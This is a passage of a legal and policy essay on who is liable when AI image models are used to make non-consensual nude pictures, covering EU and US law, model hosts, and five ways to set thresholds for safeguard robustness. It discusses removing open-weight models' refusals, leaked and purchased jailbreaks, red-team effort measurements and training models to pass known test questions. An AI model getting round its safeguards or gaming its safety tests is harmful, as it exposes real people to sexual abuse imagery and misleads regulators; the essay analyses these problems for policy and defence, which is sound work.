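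Alexandersson therefore goes too far in writing that it is illegal to upload and share undressing add-ons on sites that people in the EU can reach. He also treats the maker of an add-on as the provider of a forbidden system, while calling it uncertain whether the ban covers model weights alone. These views are hard to reconcile, because an add-on can't produce anything until someone loads it into a model, so it is even further from being a complete system than the weights are. The case is much stronger against a person who combines the model and the add-on in a ready-made online app.

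### The hosting site

Article 5 forbids people to place a forbidden system on the market, put it into service or use it. Placing on the market means supplying it there for the first time, so a site that merely stores someone else's upload has probably not broken the ban. Its main duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA):

- The site must give people an easy way to report illegal content.
- It is not liable for a user's illegal file as long as it does not know about the file. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the file or block access.
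- A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination.
- No authority may require the site to monitor everything that users upload.

If the altered copy's page advertises undressing, a single report should be enough. If the file is called "Test model" and has no description, whoever reports it has to explain what it does, and the host may need to test it.

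The DSA also protects the host if the file isn't illegal. It defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or through an activity connected with it. If the hobbyist's free upload does not count as marketing, it does not break the AI Act, so the host has no duty under the DSA to remove the file unless it breaks another law.

Bouchaud and Semenzin report that Hugging Face held more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million hosted apps, called Spaces, in July 2026. A search for Spaces tagged as unsafe for work led to undressing tools that ran on Hugging Face's own computers. The company's rules already forbade sexual content without explicit consent, and the researchers informed the company before they published. It then knew about any tools they had identified, but not necessarily about every other undressing tool on the site. In a 2021 case about YouTube,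 the EU's Court of Justice held that general awareness of illegal uploads is not enough to make a platform liable.

It matters more that Hugging Face runs the tools. The DSA counts cloud computing as hosting, so supplying the computing power does not automatically end the host's protection from liability. A host that recommends or promotes a particular undressing app plays a more active part, so it is much more likely to lose that protection.

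Hugging Face's executives once wrote that "responsibility lies with society as a whole" for deepfake pornography. Transformer, which quoted this, asked whether the company was itself looking for models that make such content and got no answer. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), a US senator asked what review Hugging Face had done before a Space or other hosted tool became public. These are reasonable questions, but a site can comply with the basic hosting rules without reviewing anything in advance.

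The Digital Services Act (DSA) places stricter duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce risks such as gender-based violence. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief for the German think tank Agora Digital, objects that the sites where most of the harm occurs are too small for these duties and often operate from outside the EU. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the DSA also doesn't cover standalone undressing apps, because it regulates intermediaries such as platforms and search engines.

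Data protection law may be stricter for hosts. In December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled against the operator of an online marketplace where someone had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. It held that the operator should have identified advertisements with sensitive personal data before publication and checked who had placed them, and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties. The ruling could matter for an add-on that is named after a real woman and reproduces her face for sexual pictures. A general model with its refusals removed is much less likely to count as her personal data.

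### The user

The user who makes the picture is the most blameworthy of the four, but the AI Act does not cover purely personal use. Alexandersson overlooks this and writes that making such a picture on a home computer directly breaches the ban.

National criminal law has to deal with private users. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that a 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing manipulated pictures that appear to show someone in sexually explicit activity. The requirement doesn't cover a user who never shows the picture to anyone, although a member state may criminalise that too. The colleague can also rely on national rights to her image, privacy and dignity, which the ban leaves intact.

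### Correcting a release that nobody can recall

Under recital 12, the measures that a provider takes to correct misuse have to be reasonable in view of the system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The developer in the example can't delete copies from other people's computers, so the law can't sensibly require a recall. But it can still do several things:

- replace the version on its own page with a safer one,
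- warn companies that have built products on the faulty version,
- send hosting sites the digital fingerprints of altered copies and ask them to remove these,
- use what it has learned before it releases the next model.

These measures make forbidden tools harder to find but do not eliminate them. People who want to make fake nude images of colleagues will keep the old version even when a safer one is available. A fingerprint identifies only exact copies, so a trivial change to the file defeats it.

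A court should be wary if a developer argues that it owes almost no correction because its chosen form of release makes correction impossible. The duty to correct misuse is in Article 5 itself, so a recital cannot cancel it. The recital's allowance also covers only corrective measures. A developer that knows it can fix little after release has all the more reason to test the model thoroughly beforehand, including with the bundled filter deleted.

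The duty probably does not cover everything people do with altered copies. If the hobbyist has made a significant technical modification, the original developer has no clear duty under the ban to pursue the altered copy. But if the hobbyist has merely published instructions for switching off a filter, the fault still lies in the original system, and its developer has to respond.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

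The AI Act provides for fines but gives no right to damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives one for products marketed from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Member states have to write it into their own law.

The colleague's first difficulty is that the directive covers only certain kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, and some damage to property and data. She may have a claim if a doctor diagnoses her with depression caused by the picture, but not if she is humiliated without becoming ill, because an invasion of privacy is not enough on its own.

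Another difficulty is that the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research is normally exempt, but a company that charges for its model or takes users' personal data in return for it is not. Many open-weight developers give the model away and earn money from a paid online version. The free release then looks like part of a business, but the courts will have to decide whether it is exempt. If another company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, that company is liable for defects in the model.

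Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available on the market counts as its manufacturer. This rule also does not cover a hobbyist who acts outside any commercial activity. Where no product-safety rule defines a substantial modification, the directive requires that the change alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and that it create a new hazard or increase the risk.

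A careful developer of an open-weight model will write in its risk assessment that people are likely to remove the refusals. Under the directive's test, the removal may then not be a substantial modification, and the hobbyist who makes it may not count as a manufacturer even if he sells the altered copy. Oddly, a developer that never considered the removal could find it easier to pass responsibility on. A court could avoid this result by asking what a competent assessment would have foreseen.

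The original developer can still argue that its model was not defective when released. The colleague would answer that the defect was there from the start, because the refusals were so easy to remove. If she wins that point, the directive does not allow the developer's liability to be reduced because a third party also contributed to the harm. The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2023.

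The case would therefore depend on what safety people are entitled to expect. No developer has shown how to make an open-weight image model's refusals permanent, so a court may hesitate to call every such model defective. The colleague would have a much better case if the model could already undress people in images when it was released. The developer would then have broken the EU ban, which is probably a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, and the directive lets a court presume a defect when such a requirement is broken.

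### American claims against a developer

In the United States, someone harmed by an altered model could sue its original developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. No reported decision seems to address an open-weight model whose safeguards a third party removed, so lawyers have to argue from older cases about machines.

New York's highest court decided the best-known of these cases. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the machine's design, even if it could have foreseen the change. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a safety device. Such a warning protects workers who don't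 know the danger, but it doesn't stop a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals to get the content they block.

The New York court made an exception in a 1986 case about a forklift truck with a removable overhead guard, holding that a manufacturer may be liable if it deliberately designed the product to work without the safety device. A separate filter that users can switch off resembles that guard, while refusals trained into the model are more like the moulding machine's gate. Courts in many other states hold manufacturers liable for alterations they could foresee, so an open-weight developer would be in a weaker position there.

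Garcia v. Character Technologies offers some support for suing the developer of an underlying model. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. She also let a claim proceed against Google, which had allegedly supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. However, this was only an early ruling by one trial judge. Google also allegedly helped build the product, whereas an open-weight developer may never have heard of the hobbyist who removed its model's safeguards.

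A negligence claim requires the victim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her harm. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it was expected to prevent. Suppose removing nudity from the training data costs $500,000, and the altered model produces 10,000 harmful pictures that each cause $2,000 of harm. If removing the nudity would have prevented 1,000 of these pictures, it would have avoided $2 million of harm, and the developer was careless not to do it. If it would have prevented only 100, because modifiers can easily put the nudity back, it would have avoided $200,000 of harm and was not worth its cost.

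Even in the first case, a typical victim would probably lose. She normally has to prove that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the picture of her, but it would have prevented only one picture in ten. The developer could therefore be careless towards victims as a group and still pay none of them. American law also restricts claims for purely emotional harm, so it is harder to sue over an intimate picture than over a physical injury.

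In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for some altered copies of their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Derivatives included copies that someone else had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a copy with more than that, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model and taken over responsibility for it.

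That limit is 30 per cent of the bill's training threshold, close to the Commission's one third. The Commission's figure indicates when a modifier takes on duties, but it does not make the original developer responsible for smaller changes. SB 1047 would have made the developer responsible for them, so the developer would have had to plan for someone cheaply removing the refusals. The bill would not have covered the image model in the example, which is far too small and could hardly cause a critical harm. Newsom objected mainly that the bill judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. California's later law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, relies mostly on transparency.

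### Whether the original developer should be liable

The argument for making the original developer pay for what altered copies do has four steps:

1. The developer knows that someone will remove the safeguards.
2. It can prevent the resulting harm more cheaply than anyone else.
3. Nobody can undo the release.
4. The developer should therefore be liable for the harm.

Anyone who releases a popular open-weight model today should expect copies with the safeguards removed to appear within days. But the makers of cameras and photo editors can also foresee abuse, and few people would hold them liable for all of it. Foreseeability is a reason to require precautions, but it does not show that a developer who has taken every reasonable precaution should be held liable.

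Whether the developer can prevent the harm with the least burden depends on the precaution. Refusal training is cheap but doesn't last. Removing nudity from the training data makes abuse somewhat harder until someone retrains the model on nudity, but it also prevents some lawful uses. Keeping the weights private works, but it deprives every lawful user of the model, and it prevents little harm if equally good models are already available. A hosting site can compare uploads with the fingerprints of deleted files for very little money, so it can stop many altered copies more cheaply than the developer can. The developer's decision matters most when its model can do something no other open model can.

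The strongest part of the argument is that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. The provider of a hosted system can release it cautiously and fix what goes wrong, but an open-weight developer gets only one attempt. This supports a demanding assessment before release, in which the developer tests the model without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but it is a much weaker reason for unlimited liability afterwards. A university or a start-up could not compensate thousands of victims, so many of them would get nothing, and the threat of liability would mainly discourage small developers from publishing. Köver similarly warns that overregulation would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

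AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, opposed holding providers liable when others get round or remove adequate safeguards, while legislators were still negotiating the ban. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue that the ban should cover only providers and deployers who failed to put adequate safeguards in place, because nobody can guarantee that users won't get round a safeguard. They say a system should not be illegal just because people can jailbreak it with considerable effort. If a third party builds on a model and removes its safeguards, they think that party should be liable and Article 5 should apply to the new system.

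They call on developers to put safeguards in the underlying model as well as in the prompts, to test regularly and to provide a way to report weaknesses. They also want apps that edit pictures of real people to obtain those people's consent, with exceptions for art and satire. The final text of Article 5 is close to their position on safeguards.

Their two limits on responsibility conflict for open-weight models. The first excuses a provider whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass, but removing an open-weight model's refusals takes very little. The second still excuses the developer because someone else removed them. That is fair to a developer who has done what it could, but the person who removed the refusals is often anonymous, and the victim may have nobody to sue.

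Agora Digital recommends that the EU's ban also cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which place links to undressing tools beside a named person's portrait or biography. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found deepfake pornography associated with 50 of them. Of those 50, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in Parliament.

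The study shows that the problem is serious, but it is weak evidence about open-weight models. Manipulated pictures were online for eight of the 50. Some of the other results were search entries for pages that no longer existed or perhaps never had pictures. The researchers did not examine which models people had used. Their summary leaves open whether "misuse" should make the original developer liable, or only the people who alter, share and use the model. Limiting liability to the second group is compatible with AlgorithmWatch's position and would close the gap for free uploads.

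Shultz and colleagues also propose duties of care for hosts, app stores, payment companies and domain registrars, with liability for "failure to prevent" based on British law. In Britain, a company is guilty if someone associated with it commits bribery or fraud for its benefit, unless it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent this. If the EU adapted this rule for model hosts, a site would be liable for forbidden models that users upload unless it had taken steps such as comparing files with known fingerprints and checking add-ons named after real people. Legislators would have to define these procedures narrowly, because the DSA forbids any general duty to monitor uploads.

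## Where a compliance threshold could be set

Words like "adequate" and "reasonable" leave regulators and courts to decide how much resistance to misuse is enough. They could set the threshold in at least five ways:

- a fixed pass mark in a prescribed test,
- parity with the best current practice,
- a minimum effort that an attacker has to spend,
- reasonable care, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents,
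- a safety case, in which the provider argues from evidence that its system is safe enough.

### China's fixed pass mark

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, set numerical thresholds for refusals in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, published in February 2024. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, kept the same thresholds and took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

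The provider builds three banks of test questions and draws random samples from them:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

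The banks must cover every language and type of output the service offers, and the provider updates them at least once a month. For the 90 per cent mark, people check one sample of answers and software checks another. The 31 risks range from inciting subversion of state power to age discrimination and the unauthorised use of someone's likeness. The 2025 standard puts the 90 per cent mark in its main text, but the two marks for refusals only in an appendix of reference methods.

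With a fixed threshold, a provider knows before launch what it has to achieve, which matters when a breach can lead to a large fine. A small firm can run 1,600 questions without hiring a team of experts, and an official can check the result without weighing costs against harms.

But the 90 per cent threshold combines results for very different kinds of content. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on the unauthorised use of a person's likeness, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 10 of them. The service may fail 100 of the sampled questions, so it could get all 10 wrong and still pass.

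Chance also affects the result. A model can fail up to 15 questions in a sample of 300 and still pass. If the question bank is large, a model with a true failure rate of 7 per cent will pass about one test in ten, and a provider that drew ten fresh samples would have about a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once. The 2024 document lets providers assess themselves, although the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign the report.

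Another weakness is that the thresholds apply to the model and not to the whole AI system. Both documents define model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing. OpenAI's image system relies heavily on blocks outside the image model, so it might well fail such a test for sexual content even though its users rarely see a forbidden picture.

### Training to the test

A published pass mark gives providers a reason to improve the score instead of the system. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions to optimise the model and then testing it again. Learning from failures is sensible, but a model's answer to a question it has trained on is poor evidence of how it will respond to a new one.

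Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of forbidden requests and the threshold is 95 per cent. The provider trains it on the 500 questions in its refusal bank, and it then refuses 99 per cent of those questions but only 85 per cent of similar requests it has never seen. The model passes easily, although it gives forbidden answers to new requests three times as often as the threshold allows. Engineers can cause this without cheating, just by fixing whatever failed in last month's test. A provider also gains nothing under the rule by improving from 95 per cent to 99.

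*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST, the American standards agency, advises developers to keep training data and test data apart and to measure any overlap. A regulator could also write a secret bank of test questions, but the provider of a hosted system can record every prompt it receives, so the questions would stay secret only until they were first used. A more practical method is to write a few hundred new questions for each official test and compare the model's scores on the old and new questions. A model that scores 99 per cent on the old bank and 85 per cent on the new one has learned the old bank.

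One argument for waiting is that a threshold written into law today might rest on a bad test. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. The best reply is that a pass mark can still work as a minimum requirement. Passing proves little, but a provider that fails a test it wrote itself can hardly claim that its safeguards are adequate.

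### Parity with the best current practice

Under a parity rule, a system has to resist misuse about as well as the best comparable products. The EU ban includes a version of this rule by referring to the state of the art. EU law on industrial pollution has a more developed version. Officials collect data from factories, publish the emission levels that the best available techniques achieve, and normally give existing plants four years to comply.

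Such a rule requires only what somebody has already done, and it becomes stricter as the technology improves. The danger is that a whole industry may be careless. An American court addressed this in 1932 in the T.J. Hooper case, in which two tugs had each lost a barge in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners responsible anyway, because a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful device.

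A compliance threshold could borrow standards from other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields like aviation and nuclear power. A company therefore could not score well just by doing better than its rivals. However, the study graded companies' written commitments, not how well their filters work. For filters, a regulator could require parity with competitors and also set a minimum level that applies however poorly those competitors perform.

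Parity also puts small firms at a disadvantage, because the best filters may be trade secrets that a start-up can't copy. A period for catching up would help, but four years would be too long for AI because it would span several generations of models.

### A minimum effort for the attacker

A regulator could instead require that a capable attacker needs at least a stated amount of time, money or skill to get forbidden output. No AI law appears to contain such a rule, but makers of safes have long used one. A safe with the American rating TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of actual work by testers with common tools. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, assessors assign points to an attack for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes.

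*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could measure the effort needed to evade an AI assistant's safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer then plots the number of requests each tester has gotten answered against the time the tester spent evading the safeguards.

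Account bans would slow these testers down and make the results erratic, so the system only tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. The amount added depends on how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which a separate team finds out.

The method can also account for what a novice could spend. The imagined developer buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever they cost less than a novice might pay, and the paper assumes that a novice has less than $30,000. If jailbreaks cost $20 for one system and $20,000 for another, the prices are good evidence that the second system is harder to misuse.

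Effort is a better measure of deterrence than a success rate because it combines filters, bans and identity checks in a single figure, whereas a success rate per attempt leaves out bans. The difficulty with measuring effort is that anyone can copy a published jailbreak in minutes.

A rule on effort can deal with this if it refers to the easiest method available at the time of the test, including anything an attacker can find online. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues let their testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks, and they continue the tests after launch. The measured effort then drops sharply when a jailbreak leaks and rises again when the provider blocks it.

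The right number of hours depends on what the attacker wants. Someone angry with a former partner might spend an evening making a fake nude picture, but probably not a month. A person planning a weapon may have months, so a limit that deters the first person could be useless against the second.

### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Negligence law doesn't set a level of resistance. Judge Hand put its comparison of costs and harms into a formula in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, leaving the precaution out is careless when

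B < P × L

Most precautions only reduce the probability of harm, so P should be the reduction that the precaution achieves.

Suppose users of an image generator make 100,000 abusive attempts a year and 3 per cent succeed. A second output filter would halve the success rate to 1.5 per cent. It would cost $200,000 a year to run and would wrongly block 200,000 lawful pictures a year, each worth $1 to the person who wanted it. The total cost is therefore $400,000 a year, or $4 per abusive attempt. If each forbidden picture does $2,000 of harm, the filter prevents an average of $30 of harm per attempt (0.015 × $2,000), which is more than the $4 cost, so the provider should install it.

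Suppose the provider could stop the remaining 1,500 pictures by having employees check every picture of a person, at a cost of $20 million a year. The checks would cost $200 per abusive attempt, again to prevent $30 of harm per attempt. A provider that decided against them would not be careless, even though 1,500 people a year would be victims of its product.

The formula focuses on what the provider could have done, which is usually what a court needs to know. It also includes the cost of false refusals without a separate rule. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft similarly recommends comparing the costs and benefits of planned safeguards, using numbers where possible and words otherwise.

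A court can use the formula without putting an exact price on humiliation, which many people will say is impossible. In the example, the filter is worth installing if each picture causes more than about $267 of harm, and few judges would put the harm of a realistic fake nude below that. Estimating the harm at $200 per picture instead of $2,000 would reverse the result, because the filter would then prevent $300,000 of harm at a cost of $400,000. The formula is least useful in close cases, and for CSAM, where many people reject any trade-off between the provider's costs and the harm.

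### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The idea comes from older industries. Britain began to require a safety case for each offshore installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British military standard and distinguishes two forms for AI. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability, or that safeguards control a model that has it.

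Clymer and colleagues give an example of the second form. Their main claim is that the AI assistant does not raise a certain risk above a threshold T. They split this into smaller, checkable claims, for instance that the test requests resemble what real abusers would ask, that the testers are more competent than novices, and that the developer will correct problems within a month.

The example estimates the yearly risk as

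R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) is the distribution of time people are willing to spend, so the integral is the average chance of success. The assistant's uplift is R with the assistant minus R without it.

Suppose people make 50 attempts a year at something that does $10 million of damage when it works. The average chance of success is 1 per cent without the assistant, 5 per cent with an unprotected one and 1.5 per cent with a protected one. The expected yearly damage is then $5 million, $25 million and $7.5 million. The safeguards cut the uplift from $20 million to $2.5 million, which would be acceptable if the threshold T were $3 million.

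Safeguards lower the risk in this calculation by slowing the attacker down. If a project needs 60 answers and an unprotected assistant gives three a day, the project takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, an attacker who would give up after a month would not finish.

#### Official guidance

The UK AI Security Institute, which helped to write the example, has proposed a process that leads to such an argument. According to the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer should:

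1. state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom,
2. list the safeguards it plans to use,
3. collect evidence that they work, with third parties either gathering or assessing it,
4. plan regular reassessment,
5. decide whether all this is sufficient and explain why.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one way to connect test results with a decision to release a model. The institute does not specify how much resistance is enough.

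The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to requiring a safety case. Companies that sign its safety chapter set criteria for acceptable risk and write a report that justifies the release of each model. Their safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning for the way they release the model. But the chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so it does not apply to most image generators.

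American guidance is voluntary and unfinished. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft (NIST AI 800-1) lists CSAM and non-consensual intimate images among the harms it covers. It advises developers to give testers at least as much information as an attacker would have, and to find the lowest level of access at which testers succeed, from ordinary use up to possession of the weights. The second draft dates from January 2025, and NIST listed no final version in early December 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a newer draft about measuring uplift.

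#### Whether a safety case proves anything

A safety case can cover everything relevant about a product, including its users, its bans and how quickly the provider fixes problems. The provider has to explain all this, which is fair because it has most of the information.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe. An AI company that wants to launch a product next month is under pressure to make the same assumption about its model. MIRI, an American research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asks in *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* for risk thresholds that include specific, quantitative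 measures and undergo third-party review. Outside review and a published value of T would make it harder for a company to argue its way to the conclusion it wants.

A bigger problem for image generators is that the example concerns slow, complicated crimes. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as more than two weeks of work, and they acknowledge that a safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm. A fake nude takes one successful request, so a provider could not rely on abusers giving up halfway. It could still write a safety case, but it would have to argue that the rate of completed abuse is low.

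### Two generators under the five thresholds

A hypothetical hosted image generator produces a forbidden picture in 3 per cent of attempts and locks an account after five refused requests. A second, open-weight generator refuses forbidden requests equally well when its developer releases it, but a hobbyist can remove its refusals in an hour. Both rarely refuse harmless requests.

**Fixed pass mark.** Both generators would usually pass the Chinese refusal test if examiners count filter blocks as refusals. Each fails 9 of 300 questions on average, and the limit is 15, so each would pass about 98 per cent of the time. The open-weight model's altered copy would fail almost every question, but the test comes before the alteration. The score doesn't count the hosted generator's bans, although both Chinese documents separately require services to suspend users who keep entering forbidden requests.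 TC260 set the threshold for suspension at three such requests in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the provider choose the number.

**Parity.** The result for the hosted generator depends on how testers measured the 3 per cent. If they used an adaptive attack like the one in *RISE*, the generator is about as good as the best system in that study. If they used old, published prompts, it is behind, because under 1 per cent of such prompts worked on leading products. The open-weight generator compares well with other open-weight models, many of which refuse nothing, but very badly with hosted systems once someone has altered it. A parity rule must therefore define which products are comparable. If it compares open-weight models only with each other, their developers have little reason to improve.

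A compliance threshold could require that forbidden content take a minimum amount of effort to produce. At 3 per cent per attempt, a user needs 23 attempts for an even chance of success, or 23 minutes if each attempt takes a minute. But the fifth refusal locks the account, so the user needs four extra accounts. If each takes an hour to set up because the provider checks phone numbers and payment cards, the total is nearly four and a half hours, most of it due to the bans. The hosted generator would therefore pass a four-hour rule and fail an eight-hour one. The open-weight generator takes an hour to alter, but this only has to be done once. If a thousand people download the altered copy, the hobbyist's work averages 3.6 seconds per person.

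**Reasonable care.** The hosted generator has the same 3 per cent failure rate as the one in the Hand example. If its provider could halve that rate with a $400,000 filter and has not done so, the provider has been careless, even if 3 per cent seems low. For the open-weight developer, the result depends on how much harm its precautions would prevent when people can download other models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft uses marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow. That is reasonable for one developer, but if ten companies release similar models, each can say its own release is harmless because the other nine are available.

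**Safety case.** The hosted provider could plausibly argue that its system is safe enough, at least for pictures of adults, if it has tested the system hard and fixes faults quickly. The open-weight developer could not use the argument in Clymer and colleagues' example, which includes the claim that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. That claim is plainly false for an open-weight image model. The developer would have to show that the model can't make forbidden pictures even without its refusals, which is impossible because this model can make them.

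| Threshold | Hosted generator | Open-weight generator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pass mark | Passes | Passes as released, fails once altered |
| Parity with best practice | Passes if the test was adaptive | Passes only against other open-weight models |
| Minimum effort | Passes at four hours, fails at eight | Fails |
| Reasonable care | Fails if it lacks a cheap, effective filter | Depends on what other models people can get |
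| Safety case | Plausible for pictures of adults | Very unlikely |

Of the five options, only the fixed pass mark treats the two products alike, which is a serious flaw because one of them is far easier to misuse. A threshold for safeguards does not settle whether the open-weight developer is responsible for the altered copy. A court applying the EU ban might still excuse the developer on the ground that removing the refusals was a significant technical modification.

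### Whether the threshold should rise with severity

The more harmful a kind of picture is, the lower its failure rate must be to keep the expected harm equal. If a regulator accepts a 1 per cent failure rate for nude pictures of adults and considers CSAM a hundred times as harmful, the matching rate for CSAM is one in 10,000.

A very low threshold for CSAM would be hard to check. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent attacks without a success, and in many countries testers may not legally attempt even one. The strictest threshold would therefore apply to the content with the weakest test evidence. It makes more sense to require particular measures for CSAM, such as a separate filter for sexualised pictures of anyone who looks young, and to test those measures with lawful substitutes for the material.

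People also disagree about which content is worst. The Chinese standard sets a minimum of 200 blocked keywords for each risk in its first group, which includes subversion, terrorism and pornography, and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It sets no minimum for privacy or the misuse of a person's likeness, which a European legislature would probably rank near the top.

Stricter rules for one kind of content might also lead developers to put less effort into the others. OpenAI's newer image model did better than its predecessor on nudity but worse on graphic violence, although that may have other causes. A separate minimum for each kind of content would limit this effect. It would also prevent the pooling of results across kinds of content that makes the Chinese 90 per cent threshold so easy to meet.

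### Whether false refusals should count

A provider can meet any limit on forbidden output by refusing everything, but China prevents this by capping refusals of harmless questions at 5 per cent. These questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects like gender and health, so a service can't pass by avoiding every sensitive topic.

It is less clear that European or American law should do the same. A company that makes a drawing app for small children may want to block every picture of a naked body, including medical ones, and doing so harms nobody. The Chinese rules partly allow for this, since a specialised model may leave out harmless questions on subjects it doesn't cover.

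The best solution is probably to make providers report how often their models refuse lawful requests that resemble forbidden ones, without fining them for a high rate. Regulators could then see how much lawful use a provider had blocked to achieve a low failure rate, and customers who need medical drawings or swimwear pictures could choose another product.

### Retesting after updates

The Chinese standard requires a new internal assessment after "important" updates but doesn't define the word. Clymer and colleagues propose continued testing for as long as the product is on the market.

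A short automatic test is enough for small changes, mainly to check that a fix has not broken something else. If a developer updated its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, and each update required a week of expert attacks, the developer would either stop making daily fixes or ignore the rule. Full tests should follow a new model, a new function such as editing uploaded photographs, or a change to the moderation settings. They should also take place at fixed intervals, perhaps twice a year, because even an unchanged system may become easier to attack.

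### A deadline for reported jailbreaks

Clymer and colleagues give the developer in their example a month to bring the risk back under the threshold, a figure they call arbitrary. They support it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Because the crime they consider takes so long to carry out, the risk does not pass the threshold until three months later.

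A month would be far too long a deadline for fixing a jailbreak that produces intimate images. If people use a leaked jailbreak 1,000 times a day and it works half the time, they make 15,000 forbidden images in 30 days. With a 24-hour deadline, they make 500.

There is good reason to set separate deadlines for containing a problem and fixing it. The usual objection to short deadlines is that engineers can't always find a proper fix in a day, and a hurried one may block many lawful pictures. A provider could have 24 hours to confirm a report and limit the damage, if necessary by switching off photo editing, and two or three weeks to fix the fault and test the fix. Short deadlines have a precedent in American law, which gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate picture after a valid request from the person shown.

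The compliance period should start when the provider receives a report with enough detail to reproduce the fault. Otherwise a company could gain time by leaving reports unread. Mindgard's researchers got only an automated reply when they first told OpenAI about their jailbreak. Large providers will receive many false or trivial reports, but they can sort them with the kind of software they use to filter prompts.

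For an open-weight model, a deadline can apply only to what the developer still controls.
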